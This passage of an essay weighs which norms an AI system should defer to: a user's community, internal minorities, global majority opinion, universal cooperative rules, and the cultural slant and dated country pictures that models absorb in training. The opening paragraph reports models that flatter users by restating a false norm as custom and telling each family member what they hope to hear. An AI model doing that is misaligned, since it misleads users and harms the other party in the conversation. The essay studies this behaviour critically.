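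Deference to a user's community can also turn into flattery. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, Llama restated the false norm as a fact in 75% of its answers and Gemma in 85%, and nearly all of the advice was labelled as the custom of the named country. This looks like cultural respect to the user, but the model is only repeating the last thing it read. One check is to have the other party ask too. If the system tells the brother that custom requires his sister to sign, and tells the sister that custom leaves the choice to her, it is telling each of them what they hope to hear instead of following their community's norms. Respecting a community includes telling a member unwelcome facts about it, such as that fewer of his neighbours share his view than he thinks.

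### Members whom the norms burden

The hardest objection concerns internal minorities, the people inside a community who reject its norms or are disadvantaged by them. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known version of this objection in her 1997 essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?", arguing against the view that minority cultures deserve group rights beyond the rights of their individual members.

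Okin observed that cultures concern themselves heavily with personal and family life, including marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. She argued that most cultures have also had men's control over women as one of their main aims, and that this control operates mainly in the family. A group's older men usually speak for it to outsiders. A state that protects a group's way of life is therefore likely to strengthen some members' hold over others, mostly women and girls. Her leading example was France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in several wives. When reporters eventually asked the wives, the women said polygamy had been barely tolerable in their African home countries and was unbearable in France.

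Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, offered a way to separate good group claims from bad ones in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). External protections shield a group from decisions of the larger society, as when an indigenous people reserves land that outsiders would otherwise buy. Internal restrictions limit what the group's own members may do, to keep them in line with its traditions. Kymlicka thought liberals should often support external protections and reject restrictions on members' basic liberties. He was more hesitant about forcing liberal rules on a self-governing people from outside.

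The two can occur together. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, admitted as members the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children were excluded, sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim against the tribe. The ruling protected the Pueblo from outside judges but also left Martinez without a remedy. Kymlicka himself noted a milder case, in which a tribe holds its land in common to keep outsiders from buying it, and members therefore cannot mortgage a plot to raise money.

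Okin thought Kymlicka's test would miss most of the problem, because it catches only formal denials of liberty, and much subordination happens at home without a written rule. *Haq tyag* fits her description, since no written rule compels it. In his published reply, Kymlicka largely agreed that restrictions inside the family count too.

The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri criticized Okin on different grounds, objecting that she confused religion with custom and viewed Muslim women from the outside, overlooking those who argue for equality from Islamic sources. An AI system would make a similar mistake if it presented the elders' reading as "the" norm, because that would hide the women who interpret the same tradition differently. If a Muslim user wants a religious argument for receiving her full inheritance, the system should provide one as readily as it would give her uncle an argument against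 it.

### Exit, consent and the user's own wishes

One reply to Okin is that members can leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in 1992 that a group has authority over its members only because they go along with it, so their essential protection is the freedom to leave. Okin answered in a 2002 article that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. Girls in strict communities may receive less schooling, marry early and grow up believing that obedience is a virtue, and a woman who leaves may lose her children. Many also want to stay and be treated fairly. The freedom to leave does not justify everything a community does to those who remain, but it does support a firm rule that an AI system should tell anyone who asks how to leave and should not help relatives trace an adult who has left.

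A second reply appeals to consent. A nun who vows obedience has accepted a heavy restriction, and an outsider who overrode her choice would show her little respect. But people adjust their wishes to what they think they can get, so acceptance may only reflect a lack of alternatives. Still, an AI that discounted every choice it disliked would treat women much as the elders do. It can examine the conditions of a woman's choice without judging the choice itself, by checking whether she knows what she is giving up, could refuse and keep her home and family, and can change her mind later.

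The most practical reply is to let users' own stated wishes override their community's norms. Current models do this unevenly. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave six models situations in which a local norm conflicted with someone's personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host at a dinner in India or start eating while the food is hot. Mistral almost always chose the norm, while Llama often allowed the preference. Averaged across the models, foreigners got more leeway than people from the same country as the person they were dealing with. The models also favored the norm more in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones. So in those regions, someone who dissents from her own community would get less support than a tourist who finds the same custom inconvenient.

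The human half of the study suggests that this is a mistake. Two hundred participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States judged similar situations, and they agreed least when the scene was set in their own country. Borah and colleagues used preferences written by an AI model, and most of the situations concern manners, so the results are limited evidence about serious conflicts. But they indicate that people see more room for choice in their own country's norms than outsiders do. NORMCRAFT's training norms came from the same collection, without the preferences that Borah and colleagues had paired with them.

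A user's wishes can settle only what the user has a right to decide, and the user is often not the person affected. The sister loses land if the brother gets what he asks for. Other people are also affected when a father asks for a message that will bring his daughter home, or a manager asks how to make a junior employee work through a religious holiday. Sorting requests by who would be harmed is more reliable than sorting them by culture.

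| Request | Who bears the cost | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A woman asks how to keep her congregation's fast | The user | Help, with any health warning she would need |
| A woman asks how to refuse to sign away her land | Mainly her brothers, who lose a gift they expected | Help, and describe how relatives may react |
| A village asks for help opposing a mine on its common land | Outsiders, and perhaps villagers who want the jobs | Help, as with any group's public case |
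| A brother asks for a deed that waives his sister's share | Someone outside the conversation | Wait for her own informed answer |

Some communities would reject the last row. They hold that the land belongs to the lineage, that a brother or father speaks for the family, and that asking the sister privately is an insult. The rule that an adult must speak for herself about her own property and Kymlicka's distinction between protecting a group and restricting its members both come from outside such a community. So a system that follows the norms of the user's community still needs a standard from outside it, at least whenever the user wants something from another member.

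## Global majority opinion and norms found in every society

Humanity is the largest possible community, and it might supply the outside standard that a family or a congregation lacks. "Humanity's norms" could mean either global majority opinion or the rules that nearly every society shares. A practice accepted in only a few very populous countries could have majority support worldwide even though most societies reject it, so a developer has to decide which meaning to use.

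### Counting people or counting countries

Suppose a developer polls every adult in a world of five countries about a single practice.

| Country | Adults (millions) | Share who approve | Adults who approve (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 35% | 350 |
| B | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| C | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| D | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| E | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| World | 1,600 | | 770 |

Worldwide, 48% of people approve of the practice, just short of a majority. It wins easily if each country gets one vote, because most people approve in four of the five countries. The average of the five national approval rates is 63%, which looks like solid support.

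Counting persons treats all adults equally, but it lets country A outweigh everyone else. Counting countries gives an adult in D ten times the weight of an adult in A. It also records A as a plain "no", although more people approve of the practice there than in any other country. Condorcet's argument for trusting majorities assumes that people judge independently. People who share schools, newspapers and a religion tend to make the same mistakes, so the argument gives some support to counting countries. Fairness between individuals favours counting persons, and the developer can't determine from the poll whether fairness or independence matters more.

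Survey results can differ greatly depending on whether each country or each adult counts equally. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, combined surveys from 78 countries with 86% of the world's adults. They scored people from 0 to 100 on their support for women's equality in paid work, university education and political leadership. Between 1995 and 2022, the average score rose from 52.1 to 62.5 when each country counted equally, but only from 52.7 to 55.2 when each adult did.

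Part of the gap comes from population growth, which was faster in countries that were less egalitarian in 1995. If every country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the average adult's score would have reached 57.0. World opinion can therefore shift without anyone changing their mind. If country A's adult population fell to 700 million and every percentage in the table stayed the same, 51% of the world would approve of the practice. A system that followed the global majority would change its default in B, C, D and E because of birth rates in A. A moral conservative should find that odd, since nobody would have offered a reason for the change.

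Since no model can match every country at once, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) suggest in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that a model could aim for the average distribution of human answers, which does not depend on who wins a majority. They hypothesize that this is "the ideal goal". A distribution preserves disagreement, which is useful when a user asks what people around the world think but much less useful when an agent has to act. The agent in Rajasthan must either draft the sister's waiver or hold it back, and knowing that opinion splits 48 to 52 does not settle which. Someone must also still decide how much each country counts in the average.

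### A set of norms that nobody has

A further problem appears when the developer asks more than one question. Suppose three societies of equal size provide for daughters in different ways.

| Society | Do daughters inherit equal shares? | Must brothers support a sister in need? | Do parents pay for a daughter's wedding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes |
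| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each society provides for daughters in two of three ways, perhaps because families could not afford all three. Combining the majority answers would describe a society that does all three, which no existing society does.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that the same thing can happen when people vote on several propositions at once. The combination of winning results can be the one that the fewest people voted for. The paper found that none of 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted for the winning side on all 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. This is less surprising than it sounds, because 28 yes-or-no questions have more than 268 million possible combinations of answers, and a society's norms cover far more than 28 questions.

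When questions are logically connected, the majority answers can contradict one another. Suppose three societies agree that a daughter has earned a share of the land if and only if she works on it and work creates a claim to land. The first society accepts both conditions and gives her a share. The second accepts only that daughters work on the land, and the third accepts only that work creates a claim, so both refuse her. Each condition is then accepted by two of the three societies, but two also reject the conclusion that follows from them.

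These results undermine the claim that global majority opinion is a status quo. No society follows the full combined set of rules, though each rule exists somewhere, so nobody has tested the combination or made plans around it. Rules also depend on one another. In the Arab world, for example, sons generally inherit twice as much as daughters, and this goes with their duty to provide for their families. A global default that took equal inheritance from one majority and the son's duty to provide from another would keep the duty while removing part of what pays for it. Introducing such a set anywhere would be a reform, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer.

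A developer who counts support for whole sets of norms instead of single rules, and adopts the most common set, could make one country's norms the "global" default. If each society has its own set, the set with the most supporters will be that of the most populous society.

### Seven rules in 60 societies

Rules that nearly all societies share avoid this counting problem, since a rule that everyone holds wins under any method. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for such rules in the records of anthropologists. They start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. From game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, they derive seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should regard as good:

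- helping family;
- helping one's group;
- returning favours and injuries;
- being brave;
- deferring to superiors;
- dividing disputed goods fairly;
- respecting what others already possess.

They selected 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed accounts of a people's way of life. The societies came from six regions and were chosen to limit the effect of societies copying one another. They then checked whether each of 3,460 paragraphs about morals and norms presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuukese valued respect for property.

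This is good evidence against the view that moral codes have nothing in common, but it does not show that all 60 societies hold all seven rules. The average society had evidence for 4.4 of them. The records showed approval of respect for property in 54 societies but of fair division in only nine. Some of these gaps probably reflect thin records, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the rules. But the bar for approval was low, since a bare mention of "property rights" counted. Some of the ethnographies also date from colonial times, when outsiders often learned the custom from older men, as Chanock found in Malawi and Zambia.

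Even if every society holds all seven rules, the rules do not settle the family dispute in Rajasthan, because both sides can appeal to most of them.

| Rule | Societies with evidence, of 60 | What the brother could say | What the sister could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect possession | 54 | The sons already farm the land | A share has been hers since birth |
| Help family | 47 | She should help her brothers | Parents should provide for all their children |
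| Help the group | 44 | She should follow village custom | Her household is now her husband's |
| Return favours | 43 | Their father paid for her wedding | She worked on the farm for years without pay |
| Defer to superiors | 35 | The elders support the waiver | Parliament ranks above the elders |
| Be brave | 32 | Little | Refusing takes courage |
| Divide fairly | 9 | Sons have more duties, so they should get more | Equal shares are fair |

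Curry and colleagues recognize that the rules leave much unspecified. They found that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other, so a society can follow the rule to respect property and still hold slaves. They also had the impression that societies rank the rules differently, with some putting family above the wider group and others doing the reverse, but they could not measure this from the records. In a comment published with the article, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of such a disagreement within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness over his father. Wong doubts that every serious conflict of this kind has a uniquely correct resolution.

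People can also accept a rule and interpret it in their own favour. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared reward. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money by work done, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Similarly, a brother and sister who agree that the farm should be divided fairly may still disagree about how much each should get.

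The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that the seven rules leave out whole areas of morality, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues reply that cooperation may also explain many of these norms, but they concede that sexual morality is poorly understood. A developer could still use widely shared rules as a small set of minimum standards that no local norm may override, but they are too general to serve as a reference point for everyday requests.

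### Regional clusters and growing differences

If the shared rules are too general and nobody holds the world's average view, a developer might use regional norms instead. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that moral preferences cluster by region. Visitors to the study's website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The study collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

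Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Preferences differed between clusters mostly in strength, and less in direction.

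A developer could not safely use these clusters for other norms. Japan and Saudi Arabia are in the same cluster, but a Japanese daughter inherits as much as her brother, while a Saudi daughter generally inherits half as much. The visitors were also self-selected, and their number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Because driverless cars were barely on the roads, the answers describe opinions about a practice that did not yet exist, so there was no existing norm to preserve.

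The experiment also shows why a widespread preference may not be worth following. Visitors tended to spare people of higher social status, and this tendency was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A car that followed this preference would protect an executive ahead of a homeless person. Many people in different countries may share the preference because they live with similar inequalities, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that the preference is right.

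*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) discusses evidence that countries' values have grown further apart, although some people expect trade, education and the internet to make countries more alike. If they were becoming more alike, a global default would fit better every year. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, measuring the spread between countries' average answers to each of 40 questions about values. Across all 40, the spread grew by 28%. It grew by 42% on whether children should learn obedience and by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

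Australia and Pakistan illustrate the change. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Meanwhile, countries in the same region became more similar. The countries surveyed changed over the years, but the divergence also appeared among those that took part throughout. The divergence has slowed since the 2000s, so these figures don't show that countries will keep moving apart.

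Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes gives people the means to act on values they already held. If so, countries with different values could grow further apart as they become richer. Talhelm also considers whether contact with other cultures makes people more aware of their own and more attached to it. A single AI default for the whole world might provoke that reaction, though nobody has shown that it would.

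The values that diverged most are mostly ones that Curry's seven rules barely cover. Six of the top seven concern sex, marriage or the ending of a life: homosexuality, prostitution, divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The other is children's obedience, which is close to Curry's rule of deference to superiors. Every society may count deference as a virtue, but countries have diverged on how much it matters.

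### Attempts to ask the world

AI companies have begun to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts, without reading OpenAI's Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

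The 80% figure depends on how one AI model interpreted the Model Spec, and it does not mean that 80% of people approve of the document. OpenAI notes that this model's training had already included data on human preferences. OpenAI also chose the prompts and did not check its final proposals with the participants.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, postponed some, and rejected others as unworkable or contrary to its principles. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the update concerned guidelines for political content. OpenAI's reviewers also considered dangers that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass political manipulation. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with high authority. The public therefore had more influence over defaults that users could already change than over rules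 they could not.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to find out why people preferred some answers to others. Participants wrote and rated criteria for a good answer, and the researchers reduced these to at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants' suggestions included giving only the advantages, pointing out patriarchal power, and explaining the Islamic context. The final four criteria called for a neutral tone, factual and cited advantages, simple analogies, and a mention of gender equality, but left out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shortened lists often reflect the dominant views in their pool of participants. Participants in the original study had to read English, which would exclude most people in rural Senegal.

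The researchers then tested the criteria on new answers, with 982 participants. Individual participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A default can therefore fit a group fairly well even when many of its members would prefer a different answer.

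Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports a later and much larger exercise, in which an AI system interviewed 80,508 users of Anthropic's Claude models in 159 countries and 70 languages. Participants no longer needed English, and they could explain themselves at length. But Anthropic asked what they hoped and feared from AI, and their answers do not show which norms they want a model to follow. For example, if a user in Nigeria hopes that AI will help him escape poverty, that does not show how he thinks his family should divide its land.

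A sample of 80,000 volunteers can still leave out most of the world. Anthropic interviewed only people who used its product, which excluded anyone without internet access and anyone who avoids AI on principle. Analysts can correct some gaps by weighting responses. If a country has 4% of the world's adults but only 1% of respondents, they can count each of its respondents four times. But if those respondents are mostly young professionals in the capital, weighting gives them more influence and still leaves out farmers. Surveys with representative national samples do better, but no poll includes the earlier generations whose experience the argument from long use relies on.

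### Whether a majority elsewhere has a claim

Suppose a perfect poll showed that 52% of the world's adults rejected a practice. In the five-country example, 830 million people reject it, and 650 million of them live in country A. If the practice is a way of holding weddings in country D, where 80% approve, almost none of those 650 million will ever attend such a wedding. They have no authority over D's weddings and will not live with the results of changing them, so their numbers alone are no reason for D's families to change.

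Outsiders have a stronger claim when a practice affects them. If D's factories poison a river that flows into A, people in A are entitled to a say, even if they are a small minority of the world's population. Their claim comes from the harm they suffer, so a global poll is a poor way to measure it.

Outsiders' opinions can still be useful evidence. Someone in Peru gains nothing from *haq tyag* and may see its unfairness more clearly than the brothers who receive the land, but he knows less about what happens to a sister who refuses. If he has a good argument that the custom wrongs daughters, the agent should consider it, but a billion people repeating it does not make it much stronger.

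The rule that protects the sister's land in Rajasthan could also count against norms in rich Western countries. People there hold some of the most unusual values in the world, and North America and Europe together had only about 17% of the world's population by 2022. The Netherlands, for example, has allowed same-sex couples to marry since 2001. If most adults in the world disapprove, a system that deferred to global opinion would have to treat a Dutch wedding between two men as a departure needing special justification. Few people who want global opinion to protect the sister's land would accept that.

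If the sister asks whether her wish to keep the land is unusual, the agent can tell her that most countries' laws give daughters equal shares. That may help her answer relatives who call her unreasonable. But the share is legally hers, so she could refuse to give it up even if most of the world sided with her brothers.

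## The norms a model absorbs in training

A model has norms even if its developer doesn't choose law, custom, community or world opinion as their source. The model first learns to predict text that people have written, and it absorbs their judgements in the process. The developer then trains it further on ratings from human reviewers, written principles or both, which shifts those judgements. Checking whose norms the resulting default resembles, and how old they are, can keep a developer from assuming that it is a neutral starting point or a rough average of humanity.

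### Whose norms Claude's answers resemble

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 World Values Survey (WVS) questions to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. Anthropic trains Claude models partly with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its answers. The questions were those on which countries disagree most, about subjects such as homosexuality, religion, women's work and military rule. Pourdavood asked each question five times and compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries.

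Claude's answers followed the German averages most closely, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84) came next. The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77, so calling these values "American" is slightly inaccurate. The least similar countries were Libya (0.28), Pakistan (0.29) and Myanmar (0.34).

On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of all the national averages.

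| Question and scale | Claude's answer | Lowest and highest national average |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Is it justifiable for parents to beat children? (1 never, 10 always) | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 |
| Do men make better leaders? (1 strongly agree, 4 strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
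| Would you object to drug addicts as neighbours? (1 yes, 2 no) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |
| Should incomes be more equal? (low numbers favour equality, 1 to 10) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |

Part of this result comes from comparing single answers with averages. The question about drug addicts has only two possible answers, so an average of 1.64 means that 64% of people in the most tolerant country gave the same answer as Claude. Claude's answer still counts as more extreme than any country's, because a single answer to a two-option question falls outside the range of national averages unless everyone in some country gives that answer. The ends of longer scales have the same problem, since a national average can reach 10 only if everybody answers 10. The income question is harder to explain this way because 2 is not an endpoint, although some people in every country presumably answer 2 as well.

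A safer reading is that Claude reliably answers as the most liberal people in liberal countries do. It gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions. In a country that averages 9 on homosexuality, a user can still talk to people who would answer 3, but asking the model again will probably produce the same position.

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10, so Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family says their 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The grandparents want the parent to tell him it is wrong, but the parent's wife wants to support him. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and 12 more times, each with an opening sentence saying the user was writing from a different country. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 then judged where the advice would fall on the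 survey's scale.

Naming the country made almost no difference to Claude's advice. The average effect size was 0.11, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, and no single country produced a statistically significant shift. The advice changed position in only a quarter of the cases that Pourdavood could compare with survey data, and 60% of those changes were toward the named country's average. Claude explicitly left the matter to the user's culture or values in 3.5% of replies. It was most direct about gender and the family, where 80% of replies made a clear recommendation.

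These results apply to contested subjects and to models from 2025. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar survey answers, but the study tested no other company's models. Naming the country did improve advice about manners in the models Arif and colleagues tested. One sentence about location is also a weak cue. The coder was a model from the same family, so it might miss shifts that an outsider would notice. A human checked 40 of the coded replies and agreed closely with the coder, but Pourdavood notes that both had a Western perspective.

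A user who mentions a country is not necessarily asking for advice based on its norms. The parent of the gay son has already heard the traditional view from the grandparents, so repeating it would add little. But if the family lives in Nigeria or Egypt, they need to know what legal penalties he could face and what the neighbours might do to him. The coding recorded the value position behind the advice and how firmly Claude expressed it, so it would miss an added warning about the police if the position stayed the same. Some of the uniformity might therefore be harmless, or even what users want.

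The uniformity is still a problem for a morally conservative system. If the default resembles German opinion and barely responds to location, a Libyan family that follows local norms would bear the burden of proof, while hardly anyone in Germany would. A universalist may welcome this, because a daughter in Tripoli would hear the same case for equality as a daughter in Berlin. A developer can defend the default on those grounds, but can't claim that it preserves the status quo in Libya.

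### Where the slant comes from

Pourdavood suspects that Claude's tolerant answers come from its constitution. A principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" sets no limit, so a model that applies it consistently will choose the most tolerant answer available, whereas human raters would pull a model toward their own average. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Pourdavood ran the survey again without the system prompt that had told Claude to pick the option that best represented its view. Refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but the answers Claude still gave hardly changed. This suggests that the positions come from training rather than the prompt, but it doesn't show how much the constitution contributed compared with the text and feedback that also shaped the model.

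Training text alone can give a model a cultural slant. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) examines how a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had not yet been extensively fine-tuned, summarized laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. The model recast Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty, and German chancellor Angela Merkel's appeal for humanitarian treatment of migrants as a case for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the documents' wording.

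The GPT-3 summaries leaned toward American-style conservatism, while Claude's survey answers lean liberal. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they make it hard to treat "the norms in the training data" as a fixed set that a developer could leave alone. Further training can move a model far from the text it learned from, and someone has to decide in which direction.

### Asking in the local language

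A model might pick up local norms from the user's language, since much of what it learned in Japanese, for example, came from people in Japan. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (2026). They asked it 13 survey questions about whether acts such as tax cheating, abortion and political violence can be justified. For each country, they asked each question ten times in every language the survey had used there, then compared the model's answers with the population's.

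The answers varied by language, but they matched people's views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated the moral differences between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries and the rest of the world, while roughly preserving or slightly exaggerating the differences within each group. A Dutch user and an Egyptian user who each asked in their own language would therefore get answers that differed less than Dutch and Egyptian opinion does.

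The pattern depended on the subject. On bribery, fare dodging, tax cheating and false benefit claims, the model's answers condemned these acts almost everywhere, more strongly than people themselves did. Where many people tolerate bribes, this default is closer to national law than to local practice. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, answers in every language clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. This clustering is a firmer finding than the direction of the shift, which the paper describes inconsistently. Its results section describes the model as more restrictive than people in other countries, but its discussion implies that the model was more permissive.

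Political violence was the exception. People nearly everywhere reject it, but the model's answers varied widely between languages and were often more accepting than the population's. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model may have interpreted the phrase differently across languages. If a developer had relied on language to supply local norms, even a system meant to be cautious would have been more permissive about political violence in some countries than the people there.

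Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about language. They asked eight models to estimate how answers would be distributed, and translating the prompt into a country's language improved the match with that country in 82% of their comparisons, though the gains were modest. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average match from 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Telling the models in a Chinese prompt to answer as a Chinese person, and giving them five examples of real Chinese survey results, raised it to 0.88. Both findings can be true, since answers can move toward each country and still differ too little between countries. A developer that wants a model to reflect opinion in China would do better to supply Chinese survey data than to rely on the language alone.

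### A model's picture of a country

The values a model expresses are distinct from its estimate of what people in a country believe. A model can recommend equal inheritance shares for daughters while accurately reporting that most people in a district disagree. The expressed values determine its advice when nobody has chosen a reference point. If a developer has chosen one, such as custom or opinion in Rajasthan, the system needs an accurate estimate of what people there think. With a wrong estimate, even a system designed to preserve local norms would misjudge what those norms are.

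In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They chose 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. The models estimated how each country's population would answer ten of the survey's core questions. The researchers placed each set of answers on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on physical and economic security to a focus on tolerance and self-expression.

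When the prompt named only the country, all four models put it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. They missed by 0.15 to 0.24 units on average, on a map where a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. Without a country's name, they missed by 0.49 to 0.62. So these models distinguish between societies, but they were worse at showing how societies had changed.

| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Countries where the latest survey fitted best | Share of real change captured |
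|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | about 57% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | about 57% | 56% |

Daryani and colleagues measured the lag by finding the survey that best matched the model's portrayal of each country and counting the years from that survey to the latest one. The figures for change are medians for the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction. In the four countries where values had barely moved, the models showed more change than the surveys did.

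Some of the measured lag is probably noise. A model's picture of a country can match an old survey but not a future one, so errors can only make the model look out of date. Matching surveys at random would have produced an average lag of about 1.2 surveys, and the measured lags were 0.7 to 1.0. But the researchers counted from each country's latest survey, which for Brazil and Germany was in 2018. A picture that lags several years behind a 2018 survey is now well over a decade old.

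Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt did not help, as each model's average distance from the true position changed by less than 0.01. The models also struggled with the six countries whose values had clearly moved one way and then back: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and country reproduced both the reversal and at least half of the movement around it, and none of those four was for India. A system that tried to defer to Indian opinion could therefore miss that reversal.

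In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions using individual questions instead of a map. Their test contains 10,360 pairs, each made up of the same question asked in the same country in two different years, and covers 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models predicted what percentage of people had chosen each answer. The researchers first removed the quarter of questions on which each model had the least knowledge, so the results, if anything, overstate the models' accuracy.

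When the prompt gave no year, the models' predictions best matched the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. Naming a year often changed the predictions little. In 80% to 87% of the pairs of survey years between which opinion had moved noticeably, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's results, even though the prompts named different years. Naming a year improved some predictions and worsened about as many. It did help with earlier years when opinion had since changed a great deal, which suggests that the models had some historical knowledge that prompts without a year did not bring out.

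Averages can also hide the changes a conservative system would most need to notice. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. "Very bad" was the most common answer both times, so a test based only on the most common answer would have shown no change. Where opinion had shifted strongly, the models got both years roughly right in 35% of WVS cases for Western countries but in only about 16% for the Middle East, North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. Users in those regions are therefore more likely to get an outdated account of their own society.

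Both studies rely heavily on the WVS, so they are not fully independent. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fitted the most recent survey best, but checked only countries whose opinions the models already matched well. Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest survey fitted best when they averaged over countries. The models' pictures of national opinion are recent on average but out of date for many countries, and therefore for users who live there.

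### The democratic lag

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the legal scholar Arbel (2025) proposes that judges use models to check their intuitions about what ordinary people find reasonable. A model trained on old text would reflect what past majorities thought, and a judge who relied on it would hold people to a standard that the public had since abandoned. Arbel calls this a "democratic lag" and recommends labeling each model with the date its training data ends and retraining it regularly.

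A label that gives only a model's training cutoff date may make the model look more current than it is. *Set the Clock* (2024) tested models on factual questions whose answers change over time. The training data for Meta's LLaMa2 ran until September 2022, but its answers were most accurate for 2019. This is probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends and seldom delete old pages, so recent years are thinly covered when training stops. Developers can reduce this lag, at least for facts. Further training on such questions improved LLaMa2's accuracy for 2022 by up to 62%.

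A model can have an outdated picture of a country's norms and still express values more liberal than that country's. Suppose a Saudi husband asks a model whether his wife should take a job and what his neighbours would think. The model might encourage the job because its default favours women working, and then describe the neighbours as they were ten years ago. The advice would be more liberal than many Saudis would give, while the description would make the neighbours sound more disapproving than they are. Retraining on newer text might correct the description, but the developer would still have to decide whether to keep the advice.

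The lag raises the question of whether a morally conservative system should presume in favour of the norms in force when its training ended or the norms people hold now. Researchers who study unwanted side effects of AI agents have identified problems with each kind of baseline.

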